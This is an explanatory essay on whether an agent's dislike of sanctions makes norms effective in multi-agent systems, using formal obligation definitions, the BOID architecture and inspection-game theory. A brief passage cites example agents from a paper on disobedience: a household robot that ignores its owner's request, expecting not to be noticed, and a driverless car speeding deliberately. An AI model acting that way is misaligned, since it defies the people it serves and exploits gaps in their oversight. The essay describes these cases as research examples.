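# Whether an agent's desire not to be sanctioned is enough to make a normative system effective

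## Norms, sanctions and what it means for a normative system to be effective

A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents together with explicit norms that the agents can decide to follow or violate. The agents may be people, organisations or computer programs. Computer scientists build formal models of such systems, drawing on law, sociology and philosophy, because they want programs with different owners to share resources and trade without a central controller dictating every step. In some of these models, the definition of an agent's obligation includes the agent's desire not to be sanctioned.

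Whether agents' desire not to be sanctioned is enough to make norms effective is a practical question as well as a logical one. If it is enough, a designer of rules need only find something the agents dislike and impose it on violators. Otherwise, the norms also depend on something else, perhaps a heavier or more likely sanction, or the agents' own values.

The metro in many cities has gates that make it more or less impossible to travel without a ticket. Researchers call this regimentation. Many trains have no gates, so anybody can board, but an inspector may come through the carriage, check tickets and fine whoever has none. Researchers call this enforcement.

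*Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a paper on logics for systems whose rules change, describes both kinds of norm formally. It models a system as a set of states, with the agents' joint actions moving it from one state to another. A regimenting norm loops a forbidden move back to the state it started from, so a passenger who pushes at the gate stays in the station hall. A sanctioning norm leaves the move unchanged, so a passenger who boards without a ticket still reaches the destination but is fined. Such a norm is written as a triple (φ, A, S), which means that when the agents perform a combination of actions in A from a state where the formula φ is true, the sanctions in S follow. In the train example, φ could be "this passenger has no ticket", A the act of boarding and S the fine.

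Only the train fits the definition of a normative multi-agent system in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006). Norms in this definition are soft constraints, which agents can break, so someone has to monitor the agents and respond to violations.

Gates are not always the better option, because a gate also stops a passenger who is running from an attacker, and in many systems the designer has nowhere to put one. For example, no outside authority can physically make the owner of a web server open it to strangers, because the owner controls the server. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat the choice of whether to use gates as part of what they call the norm implementation problem, which is how to get agents to comply with the norms a designer has specified. People who design societies of AI agents now face the same choice. *Constitutional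 governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats it as an architectural decision for software that would run buildings day by day.

### Norm, violation and sanction

Norms regulate dealings between an individual and others, and they exist because a group in some way agrees that they do. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), Tina Balke and six co-authors point out that an individual alone in an environment may learn to avoid some actions and repeat others, but that these patterns are habits rather than norms.

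A norm, the judgment that someone has broken it, and the sanction for breaking it are distinct. The normative system here is the authority that issues norms, judges violations and applies sanctions. A violation is behaviour that the system counts as breaking a norm, whether or not a sanction follows. A sanction is an act, by the authority or by other agents, that makes a violator worse off because of the violation. For example, if the norm is that passengers must hold a ticket, a passenger without one has committed a violation even if the inspector gives a warning instead of a fine.

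Violating a norm and being sanctioned can occur separately. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that compete for rewards and receive their norms in plain language, such as a ban on posting toxic content. A function determines whether the record of an agent's actions violates the norm, but the penalty depends on a separate process in which agents can report each other. An agent removed from the system earns no further rewards. In the simplest version, every report leads to removal, even if the reported agent has violated nothing. Its rivals have a reason to report it because one agent's gain is another's loss.

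The same violation can also draw different sanctions. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, imagine three neighbours who pool their solar power to get a better price. One neighbour's panel fails because she ignored the manufacturer's advice on servicing, and the pool misses its target. The other two might overlook the failure, ask for compensation, trust her less next time or tell people she is unreliable, and her past record may influence their choice. Nardin and colleagues use "sanction" for rewards as well as penalties, but the formal question about a desire not to be sanctioned concerns only penalties.

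### Beliefs, desires and goals

To predict what an agent will do about a norm, a modeller usually gives the agent beliefs, desires and goals. Beliefs cover how the world is and what the agent's actions will bring about. Desires and goals are both motives, often conditional ones ("if it rains, be indoors"), and they can conflict. For example, a passenger may want both to keep the fare and to avoid a fine. A priority ordering settles such conflicts by ranking the motives. Desires and goals differ in how an agent uses them. One common type of agent compares its options by the goals they leave unfulfilled, and considers desires only to break a tie.

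In *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, the computer scientists Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre treat the normative system as an agent with its own goals, such as punishing whatever it has counted as a violation. An agent subject to a norm predicts how the system will react before deciding what to do. That prediction depends on what the system can observe, since it can't react to a violation that leaves no trace.

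None of this requires a program to literally want anything. Boella and van der Torre use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which one attributes motives to a system because it behaves as if it had them, and its behaviour is the only evidence for them. In software, a "desire not to be sanctioned" may be just a term in the calculation the program uses to choose an action.

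### When a norm is effective

Effectiveness is the degree to which a norm brings about the behaviour it requires, in normal circumstances and across different types of agent. A norm is in force if an authority has issued it and not withdrawn it, but it may still not be effective at all. Boella and van der Torre address this problem in communities of computers where a central authority regulates local authorities. Suppose the central authority orders the owner of a server to forbid some kind of access. The owner could announce a ban and then never enforce it. They therefore define the order as one about conduct, which requires the owner to count the forbidden access as a violation and sanction it.

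Behaviour that matches a norm does not prove the norm effective either. Scholars of international law have studied this problem for decades, because states write the rules they later obey. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which is behaviour that conforms to a rule, from effectiveness, which is how far the rule induces the desired change in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the level the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, except by the Soviet Union, which falsified its figures and may have far exceeded the limits. This compliance showed very little about the treaties' effect on whaling. When the post-Soviet economies collapsed, pollution fell with output, so the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental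 agreements they had done nothing to implement.

In *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, Meyer (2014) proposes a counterfactual test. A law is effective when it is a but-for cause of conduct, which means that the conduct would have been different without the law. The law's effect is the difference between behaviour with it and behaviour without it, holding other influences fixed. A law can therefore have no effect despite high compliance, as with the whaling quotas, or a large effect despite low compliance. Meyer suggests human rights treaties as a possible example of the latter, since a government may fall short of the standard at every inspection and still treat people better than it would have if it had never signed.

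Suppose that 92 of every 100 train passengers carry a ticket. If the operator abolished the ticket rule, presumably almost nobody would buy one, so the rule is highly effective. But suppose the operator keeps the rule and abolishes only the fines, and 85 passengers still buy tickets. The fines then account for only 7 of the 92. The norm works, but the desire not to be sanctioned explains only a small part of why. Evidence that a rule with sanctions changes behaviour therefore doesn't show how much of the change is due to that desire. Finding that out requires varying the sanction while keeping the rule, or knowing something about the agents' motives.

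A designer can reasonably use four criteria to judge whether a set of norms works well enough: it influences behaviour in normal circumstances, agents remain able to violate it, it works for several types of agent, and it is no harsher than needed.

A norm needs to hold only in normal circumstances, so a passenger who jumps onto a train without a ticket to escape a fire does not refute the ticket rule. Agents must also be able to violate the norm, which rules out a metro gate that blocks passengers without tickets. The requirement that the norm work for a variety of agents is harder to meet. Formal models distinguish, for example, a respectful agent, which tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system, from a selfish one, which puts its own goals first. A norm that only respectful agents follow is weak, and the designer of an open system seldom knows in advance which agents will join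 it.

The limit on how harsh sanctions can be rules out simply raising the fine until nobody dares to break the norm. It has a practical purpose as well as a humane one. If travelling without a ticket already carries the worst penalty available, a passenger without a ticket faces no further penalty for hitting the inspector.

### Why agents comply

Since effectiveness is about causes, it matters why the 92 passengers buy their tickets. Deterrence occurs when people comply because they expect to lose more from the sanction than they would gain from the violation. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, a passenger who expects an inspector on one trip in ten faces an average loss of 6 euros for travelling without a ticket, and is better off buying one. If the inspector comes on one trip in fifty, the average loss is 1.20 euros, and the same passenger is better off without a ticket, despite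 disliking the fine just as much.

An agent is intrinsically motivated to comply with a norm when it values the act the norm requires for its own sake. Psychologists use the term only for activities a person finds rewarding in themselves, while legal scholars extend it to reasons such as fairness, morality and the legitimacy of the authority. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, points out that these reasons might not meet the psychologists' definition, because they concern the institution behind the rule more than the act.

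Respect for rules means doing something because it is required, whatever one thinks of the requirement and whether or not one expects a sanction. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) identify it as the rule-following that remains regardless of what others do or think, the incentives, and the consequences for other people. Fear of a fine counts as an incentive in their scheme, so it is not part of respect for rules.

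Internalisation is the process by which compliance with a norm stops depending on external reward or punishment. A child who first brushes their teeth to avoid a scolding and later does so unprompted has internalised the norm. Internalised compliance can look the same from outside as compliance motivated by reward or punishment, and one person may have several of these motives at once. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* uses a practical criterion, counting compliance as internalised when it occurs without monitoring, even if the person does not truly believe in the rule.

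### What "enough" could mean

The question of sufficiency arises from Boella and van der Torre's definition of an obligation backed by a sanction. Most of the definition covers what the authority wants, what it will count as a violation and when it will punish. The last clause requires only that the regulated agent desires not to be sanctioned. This clause makes sense because, for example, expulsion from a community is no threat to an agent that was about to leave. Boella and van der Torre also adopt the view, from earlier work by Boella and Leonardo Lesmo, that norms are useless without sanctions. This view makes sanctions necessary but leaves open whether a sanction the agent dislikes is enough.

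"Enough" can be read in three ways, each asking more of the agent than the one before:

1. The agent has the desire not to be sanctioned, however weak it may be.
2. The agent has the desire, and it outranks the motive to violate the norm.
3. The desire outranks the motive to violate, and the agent also expects the sanction if it violates and not if it complies.

Merely having a desire not to be sanctioned seems too weak to make a normative system effective. A passenger who is late for a job interview may dislike fines as much as anyone and still board without a ticket. Boella and van der Torre describe a similar case in which a software agent owns a server and its community obliges it to let members in. The agent suspects that one member will damage the server. It would rather avoid the sanction, which is exclusion from the community, but it prefers exclusion to the damage, so it locks the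 member out.

Requiring the desire to avoid sanctions to be stronger than the motive to violate excludes cases of that kind, but it still doesn't guarantee compliance. The relative strength of two motives matters only when the agent cannot satisfy both. A passenger who minds a fine far more than a fare, but who has ridden the same line for years without meeting an inspector, expects to avoid both, so even a strong dislike of fines gives the passenger no motive to pay the fare.

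Adding the expectation of a sanction closes that gap, provided the passenger knows the rule and can buy a ticket. But an agent that ranks the sanction as worse than compliance, and is sure that violation will bring it, is deterred almost by definition, so the harder question is what produces the ranking and the expectation. Somebody has to choose the fine, pay the inspectors and make sure they fine people, and a passenger who doubts any of this will again prefer to ride free.

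## What the formal definition of obligation implies about compliance

Boella and van der Torre's 2003 paper on virtual communities defines obligation in six clauses, the last of which includes the agent's desire not to be sanctioned. Because the definition is formal, one can test what it implies by keeping all six clauses true, changing something else about the agent, and working out whether the agent still does what the norm requires. Often it doesn't, because the clauses don't specify how the agent ranks its motives.

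### The six clauses

The definition covers a conditional obligation backed by a sanction, between a regulated agent and a normative system. It treats motives as rules of the form "if this holds, that should hold". In the train example, q stands for travelling on the train, x for holding a ticket and s for the fine. V(¬x) means that the normative system counts the lack of a ticket as a violation. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so a rule beginning with ⊤ applies unconditionally. An agent believes that it has an obligation to do x under condition q, with sanction s, exactly when the following hold:

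1. q → x is among the desires and the goals of the normative system. It wants passengers to hold tickets.
2. q ∧ ¬x → V(¬x) is among its desires and its goals. If a passenger has no ticket, it wants to count this as a violation.
3. ⊤ → ¬V(¬x) is among its desires. Other things being equal, it would rather there were no violations.
4. V(¬x) → s is among its desires and its goals. If it has counted something as a violation, it wants to impose the fine.
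5. ⊤ → ¬s is among its desires. Other things being equal, it would rather not fine anyone.
6. ⊤ → ¬s is among the desires of the regulated agent. The passenger would rather not pay a fine.

Clauses 1 to 5 concern the agent's beliefs about the normative system, and only clause 6 concerns the agent's motives. A passenger who wrongly thinks that the train company fines people can therefore satisfy the definition, but one who has never heard of the ticket rule cannot.

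Clauses 3 and 5 keep the normative system from punishing people indiscriminately by giving it a desire not to do what clauses 2 and 4 make it want to do. If a passenger has a ticket, clauses 2 and 4 don't apply, and a fine would only frustrate the company's desire not to fine anyone. If a passenger has no ticket, the company's goals outweigh its desires, and it imposes the fine. The agent can thus expect a sanction if it violates the norm and none if it complies, as long as the normative system notices what happened and has no stronger conflicting goal, such as obeying a higher authority that forbids the punishment.

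Much of this structure comes from Boella and Lesmo. They argued that a model cannot assume that sanctions simply follow from violations, because somebody has to decide to impose them. They therefore modelled the normative system as an agent that decides whether to impose sanctions. Boella and van der Torre added the desires and goals that make those decisions predictable, and extended the scheme to chains of authorities that monitor one another.

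Their 2003 paper also contains a simpler definition of obligation, without a sanction. It consists of clauses 1 to 3 without the condition q and includes nothing about the regulated agent's motives. So even within this paper, an agent can have an obligation without any reason to fulfil it.

### What clause 6 adds

Clause 6 requires that s be unwelcome to the agent. Without this clause, s could be something that hardly anyone would call a sanction. For example, if a train company responded to every passenger without a ticket by sending them its monthly magazine, clauses 1 to 5 could all be true with the magazine as s.

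Some agents do not want to avoid the usual penalties. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know that the law does not apply to the rich. The paper calls this trolling and treats the sanction as the sole purpose of the violation. Clause 6 is false of such an agent, so the agent has no obligation backed by a speeding fine.

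The people whom a penalty bothers least would escape the obligation that depends on it, but the car can still have the simpler obligation without a sanction. The definition also suggests a sensible remedy, which is to find a consequence that the owner does mind. Slavkovik and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way, arguing that trolling is a reason to change the sanctions and not the norm.

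Clause 6 is still a very weak condition, since it doesn't specify how the desire ranks against the agent's other desires. It also requires the regulated agent to have only a desire, while clauses 1, 2 and 4 require the normative system to have each motive as both a desire and a goal.

### How the ranking changes the outcome

For each decision open to it, an agent in the model works out the consequences, predicts how the normative system will respond, and lists the motives that would be left unfulfilled. A motive is unfulfilled if its condition holds and its conclusion does not. "If it rains, be indoors" is unfulfilled only when it rains and the agent is outside. The agent then compares the lists using its priority ordering and picks the decision that leaves the less important motives unfulfilled. The comparison uses no probabilities or amounts, so the size of a fine matters only through how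 highly the agent ranks avoiding it.

In their Example 5, Boella and van der Torre apply this procedure to an agent with no goals and only two desires. The normative system wants some state of affairs p, which the agent can bring about by doing x. The agent desires not to do x and not to be sanctioned, and it ranks avoiding the sanction higher.

If the agent does x, p comes about and the normative system has nothing to punish. Only the agent's desire not to do x goes unfulfilled. If the agent does not do x, the normative system counts the absence of p as a violation and imposes the sanction, so the desire not to be sanctioned goes unfulfilled. The agent does x because it cares more about avoiding the sanction. Boella and van der Torre describe this as acting only out of fear of sanctions.

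None of the six clauses mentions how the agent ranks doing x against being sanctioned, so one can reverse that ranking without changing the obligation. The normative system has the same motives and would respond in the same way, and the agent still desires not to be sanctioned. But the agent now minds doing x more than it minds the sanction, so it does not do x and accepts the punishment. All six clauses are true in both versions, yet the agent complies in only one. The desire is therefore not sufficient for compliance, even when the agent is certain that the sanction will follow.

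The ordering may also rank neither desire above the other, because the model does not require agents to be able to compare all their desires. Neither decision is then better than the other, so both count as optimal, and the agent's motives don't determine whether it complies.

Clause 6 secures compliance in one situation, when the agent has no desire to avoid x. Violating the norm is then worse than complying, because it leaves the desire not to be sanctioned unfulfilled, while complying leaves no desire unfulfilled. Even a faint dislike of the sanction is therefore enough. This result is modest, because people seldom back a norm with sanctions if nobody is tempted to break it.

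The ordering ranks sets of motives, which matters when an agent has several small reasons to violate an obligation. The desire to avoid a sanction can outrank each of these reasons separately but not all of them together. For example, a passenger may mind a fine more than paying the fare, and more than queueing at the ticket machine, but less than doing both.

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes a design for agents with beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It gives a related reason for considering all the consequences of a choice. In an example taken from earlier work, Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. He also has a duty to warn Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but if Al fails to warn Bob, people will think him unreliable. If he compares only the two tasks, he misses the consequence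 that matters most. An agent that faces a sanction can make the same mistake if it weighs the forbidden act against the permitted one without considering what happens afterwards.

In Boella and van der Torre's Example 7, an agent considers the consequences and violates anyway. A local authority controls a resource and forbids a user to access it, except in certain circumstances, which hold here. A global authority wants the ban to apply without exceptions, and would treat the local authority as a violator if it did not sanction the user. The user wants to avoid the sanction but wants access more, so it uses the resource even though it predicts that it will be sanctioned. The local authority overrides its own exception and sanctions the user, whose only unfulfilled desire is the desire not to be sanctioned.

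In what Slavkovik and colleagues call direct disobedience, an agent wants to avoid the sanction but expects either to escape it or to gain more from the violation than it loses from the sanction. Their examples include a driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner, and a household robot, low on power, that goes to recharge when its owner asks for a third beer, reasoning that the owner may be too drunk to notice. In their classification, agents that break a norm by accident also want to avoid sanctions, as do agents that claim a justified exception, such as a taxi speeding with a patient on board. So wanting to avoid sanctions does little to distinguish agents that comply from agents that don't.

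Even protesters may want to avoid sanctions. Slavkovik and colleagues model an activist deciding whether to post images that a social media platform bans, for example to teach people how to check for breast cancer. They give each consideration one weight for how far it supports an option and another for how far it counts against the alternative. An option is decisive against the alternative when the total weight against the alternative exceeds the total support for it. The weight against obeying is 5, mostly from public health and the prospect of reform. The support for obeying is 4, half of it from the wish to avoid being banned, so open protest is decisive against obedience.

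Slavkovik and colleagues describe protesters in general as welcoming the sanction, but in their illustrative calculation the ban counts against protesting. The other considerations outweigh it, so the platform could change the outcome by making the ban worse. If the weights are whole numbers and nothing else changes, the ban's weight against protesting would have to rise from 2 to 8 before obedience became decisive.

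### Goals, desires and types of agent

In the two examples from the 2003 paper, the regulated agent's motives are all desires. The result changes if one of them is a goal, because Boella and van der Torre use a type of agent that uses desires only to break ties between goals. They call this type selfish and stable.

In a variation of Example 5, the agent has "do not do x" as a goal, while "avoid the sanction" remains a desire. In the train example, this could be a passenger who has resolved to spend nothing today. Only buying a ticket would leave a goal unfulfilled, so the comparison ends before it reaches the desire to avoid the fine, and the passenger boards without a ticket.

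It makes no difference if the passenger's ordering ranks the desire not to be sanctioned above the goal. The ordering covers both desires and goals, so it can include such a ranking, but this type of agent never uses it because it compares goals only with goals and desires only with desires. Requiring the desire not to be sanctioned to outrank the motive to violate therefore isn't quite enough, because the agent must also use that ranking when it decides.

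Other types of agent decide differently. Boella and van der Torre take their types from the BOID architecture, which classifies agents by which of their attitudes override others. In BOID, intentions are commitments from the agent's earlier decisions. In a stable, or single-minded, agent, intentions override desires and obligations. If such an agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. In an unstable, or open-minded, agent, desires and obligations override intentions.

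Broersen and colleagues define the unstable type in terms of intentions, not goals. Its closest counterpart in Boella and van der Torre's model would be an agent that compares desires first and considers goals only to break a tie. For that agent, a desire to avoid the fine is enough to override the goal of spending nothing.

The table shows what each type does in four cases. The six clauses are true in all of them, and the agent expects a sanction if and only if it violates the norm. The agent has no other relevant motives.

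| Motive against complying | Motive against the sanction | Agent that compares goals first | Agent that compares desires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Desire | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |
| Goal | Desire | Violates | Complies |
| Desire | Desire and goal | Complies | Depends on the ranking |
| Goal | Desire and goal | Depends on the ranking | Complies |

An agent that compares goals first weighs avoiding sanctions against its other goals only if avoiding sanctions is itself a goal, which clause 6 does not require. For an agent that compares desires first, clause 6 is a much stronger condition. It guarantees that the agent complies whenever its only reason to violate is a goal.

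An agent that drops its plans because it dislikes a fine will also drop them for other desires, including a sudden desire to do something forbidden. A passing temptation can override even its goal of staying out of trouble, so instability does not make agents easier to govern. Broersen and colleagues note that intentions exist to make behaviour stable, and that stability makes compliance more reliable when the agent intends to comply.

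In the BOID architecture, the agent's type fixes the order in which its attitudes override one another. Newer work covers how agents might reason about these priorities themselves. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present a successor to the architecture in *BOID*, as part of a project to make explicit how an agent adopts future goals and prioritises among them. An agent that reasons this way would be harder to predict for a designer who relies on sanctions, because its ranking could change after the designer had chosen the sanction.

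### Complying without a desire to avoid sanctions

Even if the desire not to be sanctioned isn't sufficient for compliance, it might still be necessary. It is necessary in the original version of Example 5, because without it the agent has only its reluctance to do x, and so does nothing. But that agent is selfish and has no other motive to comply with the norm.

Suppose we make the agent respectful by giving it the normative system's goal p, and then remove its desire not to be sanctioned. Failing to do x would leave a goal unfulfilled, while doing x would frustrate only a desire. An agent that compares goals first therefore does x, and would do so even if the normative system abolished the sanction.

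In later work (2007), Boella and van der Torre distinguish selfish, respectful and norm-internalising agents. A selfish agent complies only to avoid the sanction or gain some other private advantage. A respectful agent complies because the normative system wants it to. A norm-internalising agent has made the norm's content its own aim, so it doesn't need to think about the authority.

The BOID architecture allows for compliance without fear of sanctions in a different way, by treating obligations as a separate source of motivation. Suppose an agent wants to smoke in its office, which is a non-smoking area. The agent starts from what it observes and adds conclusions one at a time, using its rules in the order its type prescribes. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted.

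A social agent applies obligations before desires. If it wants to smoke but is obliged not to, it first concludes that it will not smoke, and then has to skip the rule that expresses its desire. A selfish agent applies the desire first, concludes that it will smoke, and skips the obligation. Neither calculation includes a sanction, so the social agent complies with the obligation simply because its design gives obligations priority.

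The local authority in Example 7 is another case of this. The global authority attaches no sanction to its order and merely counts disobedience as a violation. The local authority would prefer to make an exception, but it obeys because its highest-ranked goal is not to be counted as a violator. The model separates this judgment from punishment, so in its terms the local authority complies without facing any punishment, though one could object that being counted as a violator is itself a kind of sanction for an agent that minds it.

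In that example, the user faces a real sanction but violates the norm, because it merely desires to avoid the sanction and ranks that desire below its desire for access. The local authority faces only a judgment, yet it complies because avoiding that judgment is its highest-ranked goal. Compliance here depends more on how each agent's motives are arranged than on whether anybody will be punished.

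However, respect for obligations must also rank high enough among an agent's motives to ensure compliance. A stable social agent in the BOID architecture puts obligations above desires but below its existing intentions. If it has already planned to attend a conference and then learns that it ought to visit its mother-in-law that weekend, it goes to the conference. Respect for obligations therefore shares the weakness of clause 6. In these models, having a motive to comply never guarantees compliance, so a designer who hoped to replace fear of sanctions with respect for norms would still have to ask what else the agents care about.

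A designer who knows that every agent in a community is respectful can do without sanctions, at least in the model. But in an open system, where agents of any type may join, selfish agents need some private reason to comply, and a sanction is the obvious candidate. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has challenged accounts like this one by asking whether obedience that depends on sanctions is the right goal for norms.

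### Why the clause is so weak

Boella and van der Torre offered clause 6 as part of a definition of obligation, and such a definition should not guarantee compliance, so it would be unfair to treat all this as a refutation of their work. In their concluding remarks they stress that theirs is not a preventative control system. Agents remain free to decide whether to respect a policy by weighing the advantage of breaking it against the disadvantage of being sanctioned.

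The clause has to be weak because a stronger one would make compliance certain only by excluding everyone who was inclined to disobey. Suppose the definition required the desire not to be sanctioned to outweigh every motive against complying. Any agent that satisfied the definition and expected the sanction would then comply. But an agent that preferred to violate the norm and take the punishment would not satisfy the definition, so it would have no obligation of this kind. For example, a burglar who thought the loot worth a year in prison would have no obligation, backed by that prison sentence, to leave other people's houses alone.

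The weak clause avoids that result, and with it we can correctly describe the burglar as someone who has an obligation, dislikes prison and steals anyway. The drawback is that the definition cannot also explain why people obey. Explaining that requires the rest of the model, including the priority ordering, the agent's type and what the agent expects the normative system to do.

Boella and van der Torre's other papers treat these as separate matters. In *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2004) argue that a theory of rational decision-making has to distinguish the many reasons agents fulfil or violate obligations. They classify these reasons by the agent's complexity, starting with its motivations and then adding its abilities and beliefs. In this scheme, clause 6 supplies one part of the simplest class. An agent might strongly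 want to avoid the sanction but be unable to do what the norm requires, or it might be able to comply but have false beliefs about what its action will achieve.

An agent's beliefs about the normative system can also lead it to violate norms. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, emphasise that an agent able to reason about the authority's behaviour has many ways to violate a norm while believing that no sanction will follow. Even if such an agent wants to avoid sanctions above everything else, its reasoning about the authority leads it to look for violations that go unpunished, and a stronger dislike of sanctions would make it look harder.

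In their 2007 work, Boella and van der Torre themselves state the missing condition, which is that a sanction motivates an agent only if the agent prefers avoiding the sanction to violating the norm. Their example is a user who downloads what it wants from a website before the site bans it. The user may have preferred to keep its access, but it already has the files by the time the ban arrives.

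## When a disliked sanction deters, according to game theory

Economists and game theorists use probabilities and amounts, which Boella and van der Torre's model leaves out, so they can calculate how likely and how large a sanction must be to make a self-interested agent comply. They can also treat the enforcer as a player that may choose not to enforce if it would lose more than it gains.

### How likely and how large the sanction must be

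The standard condition comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Offenders in this account have the same basic motives as everybody else, and only their benefits and costs differ. If g is the gain from the offence, s the sanction converted into money and p the probability of being caught and punished, the expected utility of the offence is

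p × U(g − s) + (1 − p) × U(g)

where U measures how much the person values each outcome. The offender keeps the gain even when caught. For someone who is neutral towards risk, the formula reduces to g − p × s. If complying is worth zero, such a person complies when p × s is greater than g.

Suppose that a violation brings a gain of 10 and the sanction is 40. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected sanction is 8, so the agent comes out 2 ahead and violates. If the probability is 0.3, the expected sanction is 12 and the agent complies. The agent dislikes the sanction equally in both cases, and the desire not to be sanctioned in Boella and van der Torre's definition is present in both. Behaviour changes at a probability of 0.25, which is the gain divided by the sanction. (If the enforcer also confiscated the gain, the threshold would fall to 0.2.)

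For people who are neutral towards risk, only the product of the sanction and its probability matters, so a sanction of 80 with a probability of 0.15 deters exactly as well as a sanction of 40 with a probability of 0.3. Becker shows that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a percentage increase in the sanction than to the same percentage increase in its probability, while someone who likes risk responds more to the probability. Judges commonly report that certainty deters offenders more than severity does. If the judges are right, Becker's model implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

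Anything that weakens the link between violation and sanction lowers p, the probability of a sanction, or s, its size. Unobserved violations and lax enforcement, both of which Boella and van der Torre allow for, lower p. Bribery lowers s by replacing the sanction with a smaller one. If an inspector catches every violator but accepts 8 to look away, the agent still gains 2 from each violation. Doubling the official sanction to 80 doesn't help if the bribe stays at 8, and it lets the inspector ask for more, since a violator who has been caught would now pay up to 80 to avoid the sanction.

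### When the enforcer also chooses

So far the probability of detection has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that this is a mistake, because whether the police patrol a road depends on whether drivers speed there, while the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

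The enforcer now also chooses whether to inspect. Inspecting lowers its payoff by 5, and a missed violation lowers it by 20. Catching the violator prevents the loss of 20. The agent's gain from a violation is still 10, and the sanction is still 40. Each cell of the table lists the agent's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −30, −5 | 10, −20 |
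| Agent complies | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices by the enforcer and the agent is stable. If the enforcer always inspects, the agent complies. But then inspecting wastes money, so the enforcer stops, the agent starts violating, and the enforcer has a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone), both act at random with particular probabilities.

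Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its options, because a player who strictly preferred one option would always choose it. Let q be the probability of inspection and v the probability of violation.

- The agent gets 0 from complying and 10 − 40q from violating. These are equal when q = 10/40 = 0.25.
- The enforcer gets −5 from inspecting and −20v from not inspecting. These are equal when v = 5/20 = 0.25.

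So the enforcer inspects a quarter of the time, and the agent violates the norm a quarter of the time. If the sanction doubles to 80, an inspection rate of only 10/80, or 0.125, leaves the agent indifferent. The violation rate stays at 0.25, even though the agent dislikes the new sanction twice as much, because the sanction is not part of the enforcer's calculation.

Tsebelis proves this for any payoffs with the same pattern, and describes how it might happen in practice. When penalties rise, people at first commit fewer violations. The police notice that they are catching hardly anyone and patrol less. People then notice the reduced patrols, and violations return to their old level. Rewarding compliance fails for the same reason. If the agent received 2 for complying, whether or not anyone inspected, the inspection rate would fall to 0.2 and the violation rate would again not change.

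The violation rate depends instead on the enforcer's payoffs. If inspecting lowered the enforcer's payoff by 2 rather than 5, violations would fall to 2/20, or 10 percent. This is an odd result for a designer, since it suggests putting less effort into finding out what agents dislike and more into making inspection less burdensome.

The size of the sanction still matters, however. The game has this kind of equilibrium only if the sanction exceeds the agent's gain from a violation and the enforcer gains more from a catch than it loses by inspecting. With a sanction of 8, the agent would violate every time, even though the enforcer would inspect every time. Raising the sanction from 8 to 12 cuts violations from 100 percent to 25 percent, but raising it from 12 to 1,200 only reduces inspections. So the agent must dislike the sanction more than it values the violation, but disliking it even more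 doesn't reduce violations further.

It is less clear how far to trust the result outside the model. Tsebelis argues that it doesn't require people to be especially clever, since people who simply switch to whatever has been working better for them would end up at the same rates. As indirect evidence, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. That is weak support, because poor data would lead to the same finding whether or not penalties deter. Experimenters have since tested the prediction in the laboratory.

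Two other political scientists object to the game's set-up in the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990). William Bianco argues that a one-shot game misses the repeated encounters between police and public, and Peter Ordeshook objects to reducing them to two players. Both objections have some merit. An enforcer that expects to face the same public again may keep inspecting even when it catches nobody, to protect its reputation.

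### Enforcers that commit in advance

An enforcer with such a reputation has in effect committed itself to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 26 percent of the time, and the agent believes it. With a sanction of 40, violating brings the agent 10 − 10.4, or −0.4, so it complies every time. The enforcer then spends 1.3 per encounter on inspections and suffers no violations, whereas in the equilibrium without commitment it lost 5 per encounter.

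Commitment also makes severity matter again. If the enforcer can inspect only 20 percent of the time, the agent still violates under a sanction of 40 but complies under a sanction of 80.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, call it leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side responds. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, extends the idea to an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the agent acts legally as long as inspections remain. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the agent sometimes acts illegally under the same schedule, because the agent is indifferent between the two and some violations are needed to keep an inspector who has not committed willing to inspect.

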